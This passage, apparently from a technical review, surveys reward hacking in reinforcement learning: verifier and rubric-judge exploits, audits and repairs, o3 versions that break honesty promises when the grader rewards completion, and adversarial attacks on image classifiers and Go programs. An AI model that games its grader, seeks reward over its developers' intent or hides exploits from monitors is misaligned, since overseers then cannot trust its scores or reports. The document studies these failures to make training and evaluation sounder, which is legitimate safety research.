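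In simulations of simple one-step tasks, reward and correctness both rose when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The exact thresholds are specific to these simulations and would differ for a language model.

Closing the most common exploit may therefore be enough to make training beneficial, even if others stay open. That would fit Lu and colleagues' result, in which hacking never became common even though their one-time repair left a quarter of the tasks open to it. The middle case is more worrying, because a designer who measured correctness only early in training would have seen it improve.

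### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's feedback alone cannot guarantee that a designer will be able to detect hacks from the records of a training run. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and one is correct while the other is a hack. The verifier gives the same rewards whichever one is the hack, so training produces the same answers, scores and updates. A monitor that relies on these records has to make the same guess in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

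The same argument applies to corrections. An update that makes B rarer reduces hacking if B is an exploit, but removes correct answers if B is correct, and more feedback from the same verifier doesn't help distinguish the two cases. A penalty for moving away from the original policy has the same limitation. Laidlaw and colleagues could derive a guarantee from such a penalty only by also assuming that the proxy is correlated with the true reward.

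These results concern guarantees that hold whatever the correct answers are. Someone who can work out some of the correct answers independently has information that the proofs exclude. An audit provides such information by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct.

A correction that makes the hacks found by an audit less likely can also suppress correct answers, because the same network produces both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either correct or hacked, so any probability the correction then takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

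One experiment tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers.

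| Training | Correct answers on test prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier only | 2.2 |
| Verifier, with audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2 |
| Verifier, with audits of all accepted answers | 97.2 |

When the verifier alone provided the reward, it came to accept 99.4% of the model's answers, so the model looked nearly perfect by that measure. Auditing only a quarter of the answers probably worked so well because the hacks were similar, and correcting some of them also made the others rarer. The theorem assumes that audits cover every hack the policy produces. If a policy had several unrelated exploits, auditing one might do little to reduce the others.

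### Generous scores for behaviour within reach

Not every error in an evaluator leads to an exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of error in a setting where a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. The models in the study explain the decisions of an access policy, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. An explanation should cite the features that determined the decision and no others.

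Suppose three features determined the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its recall, the share of decisive features it cites, is 3/3 = 1. Its precision, the share of cited features that were decisive, is 3/8. The true reward, which combines the two, is about 0.55, but a verifier that measures only recall gives the explanation a score of 1.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against the exact reward and against flawed versions of that reward. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

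| Verifier used in training | What it gets wrong | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule of the policy | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |

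The recall-only verifier scored one model at 0.974 when its true score was 0.692. That model had learned to cite more features, as had the models trained on the sufficiency verifier, which uses a different formula. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that policies exploit over-generous scoring of behaviour they can reach. Both verifiers gave too much credit for extra features, and the model already cited several before training, so it only had to cite more.

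Whether a policy learns an exploit again depends on how far the exploit outscores better answers, so over-generous scoring alone is not enough to teach it. The decision-only verifier gave nearly every answer full marks, so in 137 of 150 training steps all the answers had the same score and the model learned nothing. A verifier that used a language model as judge also scored too high at first, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and the trained model reached 0.865.

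Which exploits a policy can reach also depends on its ability. In a replication with a different model that started at 0.672, training with the sufficiency verifier led to a score only 0.017 points lower than training with the exact reward. When further preparation had raised the starting score to 0.764, the gap was 0.087 points. A verifier that seems safe with a weak policy may therefore become exploitable as the policy improves.

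The recall-only result comes from a single run, and the drop from 0.731 to 0.692 is only about one and a half standard errors. The gap between 0.692 and the average of 0.871 under the exact reward is much clearer, and in the replication the recall-only verifier again did worse than the exact one, by 0.122. The size of the damage is uncertain, since Sufficiency lowered the score by about 0.22 points in the original experiments but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten replication runs. An evaluator can also do harm without being exploited. In the original experiments, the noisy verifier did about as much damage as the generous ones, even though the model did not learn to pad its explanations.

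### Better judges and the same rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, an older model) with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), using the same rubrics. The judge supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy that answered medical and science questions, and a panel of three leading models checked the results.

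Every 25 training steps, the study looked at the criteria that the policy's judge newly counted as satisfied. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by their points, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

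With the weak judge, a growing share of the policy's apparent gains was worthless. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistaken awards as the stronger judge, but both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. The stronger judge gave the policy fewer chances to exploit each kind of mistake, but it still made all three.

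The rubrics remained incomplete. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, three judge models chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric points rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers had more chances to score.

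In these runs, correcting the judge's errors helped even though the rubric's gaps stayed open and the policy could have exploited them more. Overall quality, measured without the rubric, still fell under the strong judge, but the drop was less than half as large as under the weak judge in medicine, and even smaller in science. However, each combination of judge and subject had only one training run.

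### Matching the remedy to the flaw

A 2025 experiment based on the party game Codenames compared remedies for known flaws in an overseer. A language model gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it reached a forbidden one. The true score was the number of correct words the program guessed, out of six. The reward was a simulated overseer's estimate of this score.

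One simulated overseer was negligent and ignored two of the four forbidden words. Another was biased and underestimated how similar two of the words were to the clue. To address this, the researchers trained a second model to criticize clues by naming a forbidden word that the program would guess too early. The overseer then only had to judge the criticisms.

Other versions of the experiment added a bonus for clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless one would, to show how much damage a policy can do when it has a direct incentive to exploit the overseer. The table gives the average true score.

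| Overseer | Ordinary training | Training with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent, with critic | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased, with critic | 2.60 | 2.40 |

With a critic, the policy scored 2.95 under both the negligent and the flawless overseer, so the critic entirely removed the effect of negligence. But training under the flawless overseer produced better clues without the critic. The critic didn't help the biased overseer in ordinary training, because that overseer judged the criticisms with the same bias, though it limited the damage when the policy had an incentive to exploit the bias.

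Ordinary training also failed to reveal much of the potential damage. Adding the bonus under the negligent overseer lowered the true score by more than a point, while the overseer's own estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. The policy had evidently not found the worst clues this overseer would accept. A simple search, which drew random clues and kept the one with the highest reward, did more harm than the trained model even without a bonus. Its true score under the same overseer was 2.16, while the overseer's estimate was almost the same, at 4.16.

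A third overseer skipped some of the correct words, so it underestimated good clues. The policy trained under it scored 3.06 in ordinary training, better than those trained under the overseers that overlooked or underrated forbidden words. This agrees with the finding that exploits come mainly from giving outputs too much reward.

### When closing a leak is enough

Whether a policy moves from a closed exploit to an open one depends on what else it can still reach. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalizing detected exploits can leave a policy that mostly uses undetected ones.

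Developers of larger systems have also reported useful training after repairs. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. In one early run, the policy obtained the reference solution from leaked copies in 12.33% of its attempts at one type of coding task. These attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned any reward on that task.

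The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. Separately, they fixed the office tasks, where a lenient judge had barely penalized invalid actions and the reward had repeatedly collapsed. They added stricter checks, shortened the attempts and gave zero reward for malformed actions. Training then remained stable from step 170 to step 270.

That stable period followed the repairs to the office tasks, so it is not evidence about the leaks. Even for the office tasks, a stable reward shows only that training no longer collapsed, since an undetected exploit can also produce one. One of the models raised its average over five benchmarks from 43.6 to 60.1, which is better evidence that the policy learned real skills. Evidently, a model could still improve substantially when the developers closed the exploits they could find, whether or not others remained.

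### Retraining the reward model in rounds

A designer can retrain a learned reward model using new judgments of the policy's latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much this helps over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers, a larger reward model chose the better one in place of a person, and a new, smaller reward model was trained on those choices. The policy was then trained against the new reward model. The models were tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the smaller reward models.

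In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. In later rounds it stayed positive, and the gap between the proxy and true scores narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round, whatever the researchers changed.

Each retraining uses answers that the previous policy wrote. The next policy writes answers unlike them, and the two reward models begin to disagree again. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well.

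Results also depended on where the policy started each round, and returning to the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had improved. By then the policy's answers had lost much of their variety, so training had fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average but did not recover the runs that had gone most wrong.

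Repairing an evaluator therefore does not automatically repair a policy that trained on the faulty version. The safest procedure in these experiments was to discard the exploited policy and train again, which loses any useful skills the policy had learned. Because the experiments used the larger reward model as the ground truth, they could not show errors that people would make in every round.

### Policies that follow the grader

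The exploits discussed so far are particular behaviours, such as padding an explanation. A policy might instead learn reward-seeking, a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This would make open exploits more dangerous, because the policy would not have to find each one by chance.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The versions came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A reward-seeking policy and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents, giving each copy opposite claims about what the grader rewards.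 If the copies then behave differently, the policy's behaviour depends on those claims.

In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty (%) |
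|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when they said the grader rewards honesty.

A similar trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions more often chose the style the grader preferred over the one a user or developer preferred. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed little. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

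Leaving an exploit open during training may also strengthen this general strategy. The average shift toward the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a copy that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Similarly, Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic.

### Whether varied training helps

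Højmark and colleagues argue that expanding the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking, although more varied training is the usual remedy for a narrow exploit. An agent that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level may learn only to run right, and moving the coin around makes that habit fail. But a policy that works out what the grader rewards can succeed wherever the coin is.

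Training on many kinds of task might favour a strategy that works on all of them over an exploit that works on only one. Suppose a training run divides 10,000 attempts equally among 100 kinds of task. The narrow exploit can earn a reward in at most 100 attempts, while the general strategy can earn one in every attempt. If the run used only the kind of task where the narrow exploit works, that exploit could earn a reward in all 10,000.

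*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if the training was varied enough. Most arguments about which traits training favours are still qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

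The experiments on o3 show that sensitivity to the grader can grow during training. They compare earlier and later stages of a single run rather than runs with more and less variety, so they do not test the hypothesis about variety or show how much variety contributed to the growth. The reasoning behind the hypothesis would also favour a policy that does what its developers intend, provided that honest work is rewarded on every task. Where honest work is not rewarded, the reward-seeking policy has the advantage, so variety is safer when the evaluators leave few exploits open.

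## Adversarial training in image recognition and games

Researchers who study image classifiers and game-playing programs have the longest record of training a system against one attack and then testing it against others. Their systems are not evaluators, but the results show how much resistance to a known attack helps against other attacks.

An image classifier is a neural network that labels the object in a picture. A change to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, can make it mislabel the object. One ordinary network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack of this kind.

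### Training on the worst image in a set

That figure comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trained networks against a described set of changes. Let x be an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and δ a change to the pixels. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training looks for

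min over θ of the average over images of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. The uncertainty set is S, the set of permitted changes. If the inner maximum for an image is small enough, no permitted change to that image can fool the network.

In these experiments, S contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value can take up to 17 settings, so S contains up to 17^3072 changes, a number with almost 3,800 digits. But S excludes adding a single white dot to a dark background, and it excludes nearly every rotation of the photograph.

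Nobody can search such a set completely, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the set, repeatedly shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that exceeds the limit. They restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and always reached similar losses. They therefore conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist every attack that relies on gradients, although they could not rule out rare images with much higher loss.

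In 2017, their network for handwritten digits was right 89.3% of the time under the strongest attack, and their CIFAR-10 network 45.8% of the time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of 98 published CIFAR-10 models, tested with the same limit, keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy more than PGD does, so the improvement is somewhat larger than the two figures suggest. Even so, after years of work on one precisely described set of allowed changes, the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

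Accuracy on unmodified images corresponds to the honest pass rate. The most robust model reaches 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, networks that were too small gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, much like an evaluator that rejects everything.

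Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. People also misclassified many of the altered images that the network got wrong, so a limit on pixel changes still allows some images that no longer have a clear right answer.

### A weak search within the set

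The guarantee also depends on the attack used in training. One alternative to PGD needs less computation because it takes only one large step. Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit on changes to the image was large, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the images those attacks produced but had no resistance to PGD, although both attacks obey the same limit.

The problem persists in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step attacks with a limit of 16. The basic version classified 74.6% of unmodified images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. A designer who tests such a network only with the attack used in training can miss this failure completely. Two modified versions avoided the collapse, but they classified only 22.5% and 25.9% of images correctly under attack and were less accurate on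 unmodified images.

### Attacks outside the set

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measures how well models withstand attacks they were not trained on. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses six attacks that designers are asked to leave out of training. Three add fog, snow or patterned noise optimized to mislead the model. The other three warp the image, alter its compressed form, or change a few pixels a lot while limiting the total change.

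The score for each attack is the network's accuracy divided by the best accuracy obtained by training against that same attack, multiplied by 100. A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the network trained against that attack reaches 60%. The score for unseen attacks is the average of the six results. The table shows networks trained with PGD on photographs from 100 classes, with different limits on how much each pixel value can change.

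| Limit in training | Accuracy on unmodified images (%) | Score against the trained kind of attack | Score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against the listed attack also helps against the unseen ones up to a limit of 4, but resistance to unseen attacks declines beyond 8. A designer who looked only at the listed attack would choose a limit of 16, which scores about 5 points lower on unseen attacks and 9 points lower on ordinary accuracy than a limit of 4. But even the most specialized network in the table scores more than twice as high on unseen attacks as the network without adversarial training.

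Other attacks outside the set do more damage. A sparse attack may change only 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph, but it can change them by any amount. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), networks trained against small changes to every pixel had less than 10% accuracy under the strongest sparse attacks.

Training on sparse attacks helps considerably. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 59% to 79% accuracy for three networks trained this way. Such figures still depend on how well the attack searches. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that another network trained on sparse attacks had above 70% accuracy under several attacks but about 32% under the strongest.

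### Why resisting one attack can mean failing against another

Even if a designer could list every kind of attack and train on all of them, the model might not resist them all, because two kinds of attack can be impossible to resist together. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved this for a simple artificial task.

The task is to predict a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to the label times a small number, say 0.03, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum averages 300 times the label with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

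The first attack may shift every feature by up to 0.06. This can move the average sum from +300 to −300, but it cannot flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. The second attack may make changes that add up to 2, distributed in any way across the features. This can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the first attack and fails against the second, and one that relies on the sum does the reverse.

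Combining the features does not help. If the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones point to −1, the input could be a +1 case after the first attack or a −1 case after the second. The classifier cannot tell which, so any answer it gives is wrong in one of the cases. Its average error across the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. An evaluator has the same problem when an exploit produces exactly the same outcomes as honest work, and the remedy is again to observe something new.

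Tramèr and Boneh note that real images are much more complicated than this task, and on CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict. They trained one network on two kinds of attack at once, using the more damaging one for each image. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can also choose the more damaging attack for each image. One of the two attacks is always a small change to every pixel.

| Network | Other attack: large changes concentrated on fewer pixels (%) | Other attack: rotation and shifting (%) |
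|---|---|---|
| Trained only on small changes to every pixel | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Trained on both attacks | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Upper limit if there were no trade-off | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Trained on both, tested on blends of the two | 58.0 | 56.0 |

Networks that each specialize in one attack set the upper limit. Networks trained on both attacks fall about 5 points short of it, but do far better than networks trained only on small changes to every pixel. Networks trained only on the other attack reached 53.1% in the first column and 0% in the second.

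In the last row, the attacker combines weaker versions of the two attacks, for instance by rotating the image half as far as permitted and using half the permitted pixel change. Both changes are within the limits used in training, but accuracy still drops by almost 10 points in the rotation case. An evaluator that stops two exploits separately could likewise miss a combination of milder versions of them.

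Training on three kinds of attack worked less well with handwritten digits. The network learned to ignore small pixel values, which left the gradients at zero. This made it seem to resist the attacks, because those that follow gradients had no direction to follow. The weaknesses remained, though, and attacks that use only the network's answers still worked. Accuracy against all three kinds fell to about 50%.

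### Methods that improved results on unseen attacks

The choice of training attack greatly affects how well a network resists unseen attacks. Kang and colleagues also trained networks against attacks that limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. The best of these networks scored 50.7 against unseen attacks, compared with 42.3 for the best network trained with the per-pixel limit and 14.0 for a standard network with no adversarial training. It did much better than the standard network against every unseen attack except fog, but its accuracy on unmodified images was 76.8% instead of 86.7%. Training on both kinds of limit took twice the computing time and raised the score only to 50.9.

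Training without an adversary produced a smaller gain without reducing accuracy. AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on unmodified images from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed limit with a price. Their training attack maximizes

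loss − λ × size of the change,

where λ is the price per unit of change. At the best change, making it slightly larger would raise the loss by about λ per unit, since otherwise the attack would have gone further or stopped sooner. The loss therefore cannot jump immediately beyond the changes seen in training, whereas a fixed limit gives no such assurance. This argument covers only attacks of roughly the same size as those in training.

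Their average accuracy against unseen attacks was 5.9% higher than the best comparable methods achieved on CIFAR-10, and 3.2% higher on photographs from 100 classes. All the methods were tuned to similar accuracy on unmodified images, so the gain did not come from sacrificing accuracy on those images.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

In games, an attacker has to win by making legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between simulated humanoid robots, including one where a runner tries to get past a blocker. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% of the runner's training time. The new blocker stayed on the floor in contorted positions that disrupted the runner's play. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

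Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first one had originally, but it had to trip the runner, whereas the first had made the runner fall without touching it.

The retrained runner also lost its ability to play against normal opponents. When the training included normal blockers too, the runner kept most of that ability, but a normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

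### Repeated repairs to Go programs

KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

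Rerunning the attack on the repaired KataGo produced a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker won every game when KataGo did not search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Amateur players can beat both the old and new attackers, which win only by exploiting specific weaknesses.

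KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In the second defense, an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced the usual network with a vision transformer to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. The table shows how often the attacker won, with the number of positions the defended program searched per move in brackets.

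| Defense | Old attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 0% (no search) | 100% (no search), 95.7% (4,096) |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Same training, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | under 5% (256) | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

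The defended program won the remaining games. With the rule against passing, for example, it won 100% of games against the old attacker and about 4% against the new one with search. The two win rates in the fourth row are for different attackers. The attacker that won 81% of games won only 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, so the nine rounds did provide some protection.

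In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from two newer attacks to its training. Another attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

Most of the successful new attacks again used rings, with small differences in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans hardly notice these differences and can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap, but the networks had to learn each variant separately. One quite different attack led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

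The rule against early passing worked better than training on examples. The passing exploit never returned, because the rule covers every premature pass, however the attacker causes it. The rule did not protect KataGo from other attacks. Training on ring positions taught KataGo about particular rings, and nobody had a similarly simple rule for recognizing every dangerous ring.

Repairs also increased the computing needed for an attack. The passing attacker took 20 days of computing on one graphics processor, and the first ring attacker took about 2,200, partly because it was trained against a program that searched ahead. Later attackers still needed little computing compared with the defended program. One that beat KataGo after the nine rounds needed less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo. Within those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against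 them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks might make the defense more effective.

Defenses for language models have a similar record. In October 2025, researchers re-evaluated a group of defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Most failed against adaptive attackers.

### How far the comparison with evaluators goes

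An evaluator can be designed to gather more evidence than an image classifier, which has to answer from the pixels it receives even if an attacker chose them. The evaluator can run a submitted program on fresh inputs, require a proof or a source, or delay its verdict until someone has audited the work.

An evaluator can also remove the access that an exploit depends on. Gleave and colleagues did something similar in the robot experiments when they hid the blocker's position from the original runner, which then won 99% of games against the blocker that lay on the floor. But the runner needed that information in ordinary play, and a normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. Moving a program's tests to a separate container interferes much less with ordinary performance, because honest work rarely needs access to the testing software. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, this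 step alone stopped most documented exploits without lowering success on honest attempts.

Like the rule against early passing, separation removes a whole class of exploits without requiring designers to list each one. Adding one exploit to a reward model's training data is more like training KataGo on another ring of stones. Designers should therefore prefer repairs that remove a whole class where they can find one, though in both cases new attacks succeeded by other means.

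In other respects evaluators have the harder task. Research on image classifiers could make progress because a small change to a photograph rarely changes the right label, so researchers have a precise set of attacks and a known correct answer for almost every one. In Go, the winner is determined by the rules. Evaluators of written work have neither a precise set of attacks nor known correct answers. Adding the word "not" can make a correct medical answer dangerous, while two equally good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. An exploit need not resemble any honest answer, so a limit on the number of changed words would exclude most exploits, and someone would still have to judge the answers within the limit.

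Increasing the computation needed to find an exploit also protects an evaluator less than it protects a Go program. An outside attacker may give up if the search takes thousands of hours of computing. During reinforcement learning, the developer runs the search anyway as part of training the policy, which can find an exploit without anyone looking for one.

The comparison fits learned reward models best. Like an image classifier, a reward model is a neural network that must produce an output for any input it receives, and it cannot run a program or check a source by itself. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on several kinds of attack, and these models likewise remained vulnerable to a kind left out of the training.

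## What can be guaranteed about strategies outside the list

Training against some attacks left reward models, image classifiers and Go programs vulnerable to others, so a designer may want a limit on what unlisted strategies can earn. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every useful proxy is hackable once a policy can change in small steps, so such a limit cannot cover every strategy. Weaker guarantees exist, but each requires an assumption about the attacker. The correlated-proxy bound, for instance, covers only behaviour that a reference policy also shows. Other guarantees start from failed attacks, from attacks used as design constraints, from similarities between attacks, or from a search for the best possible attack.

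### Counting failed attacks

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p. If the attacks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a long run of failures very unlikely, so the failures are evidence that p is low. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

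| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 61 | 4.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The third row applies to the audit in which Rajan's attacker failed on all 61 scientific tasks. The attacker made one attempt per task, so 4.8% is an upper limit on its average success rate across the tasks. On any single task, a success rate as high as 95% is still plausible after one failure.

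The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues labelled a task "robust" after three failed attacks in a row. Even the 63% in the table is too favourable for this loop, because it kept running until three attacks in a row failed. If attacks still succeeded half the time after every repair, one round in eight would end with three failures by chance. Over ten rounds, the loop would have a 74% chance of labelling the task robust.

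The bound applies only to new attacks produced by the same procedure as the failed ones. On the 53 KernelBench tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, Claude Opus 5's failures in free search would give a bound of 5.5% or lower, but the model succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the evaluator's code. The difference was smaller on Rajan's scientific tasks. The attacker that failed on all 61 could not read the tests, while another that had read them hacked one of 67 tasks from the same collection in at most two tries.

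Attempts that share an idea also provide less evidence. If 61 attempts cover only 20 different ideas, each tried about three times, the bound is closer to 14%.

A designer can account for an adaptive attacker by counting a whole search as one attempt. If each search starts afresh against the final evaluator, 61 failed searches limit the success rate of the next one to 4.8%. A reinforcement learning run is one such search, but few developers could afford 61 full runs to test one evaluator. Any further repair to the evaluator also makes the count out of date, because the searches failed against the old version.

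Training can make even a rare exploit common, so a low bound on the exploit rate may not be low enough. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 exploit attempts that all fail.

### Attacks as sampled constraints

The failure count is reliable only if the designer did not use those attacks to build the evaluator. Otherwise the evaluator may block exactly those attacks and no others. The scenario approach, which goes back to *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004), works even when the designer tunes the evaluator to the sampled attacks. Each sampled attack becomes a constraint, such as "this exploit must score at least 0.20 less than the honest answer", and the designer picks the best design that satisfies every constraint.

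Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simple rule for the number of samples. If the design has d adjustable parameters and satisfies N independently sampled constraints, it violates at most a share ε of new ones, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d).

The confidence level allows for bad luck in the sample, which might happen to contain the same attack over and over.

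Suppose a general rubric has ten criteria and the designer may change only their weights, each between 0 and 1. A judge has already decided which criteria each answer meets, so every score is a weighted sum. The designer looks for the weights that give honest answers the highest average score while satisfying every constraint. With ε = 0.05, β = 0.001 and d = 10, the rule gives

N ≥ 40 × (6.908 + 10) = 676.3,

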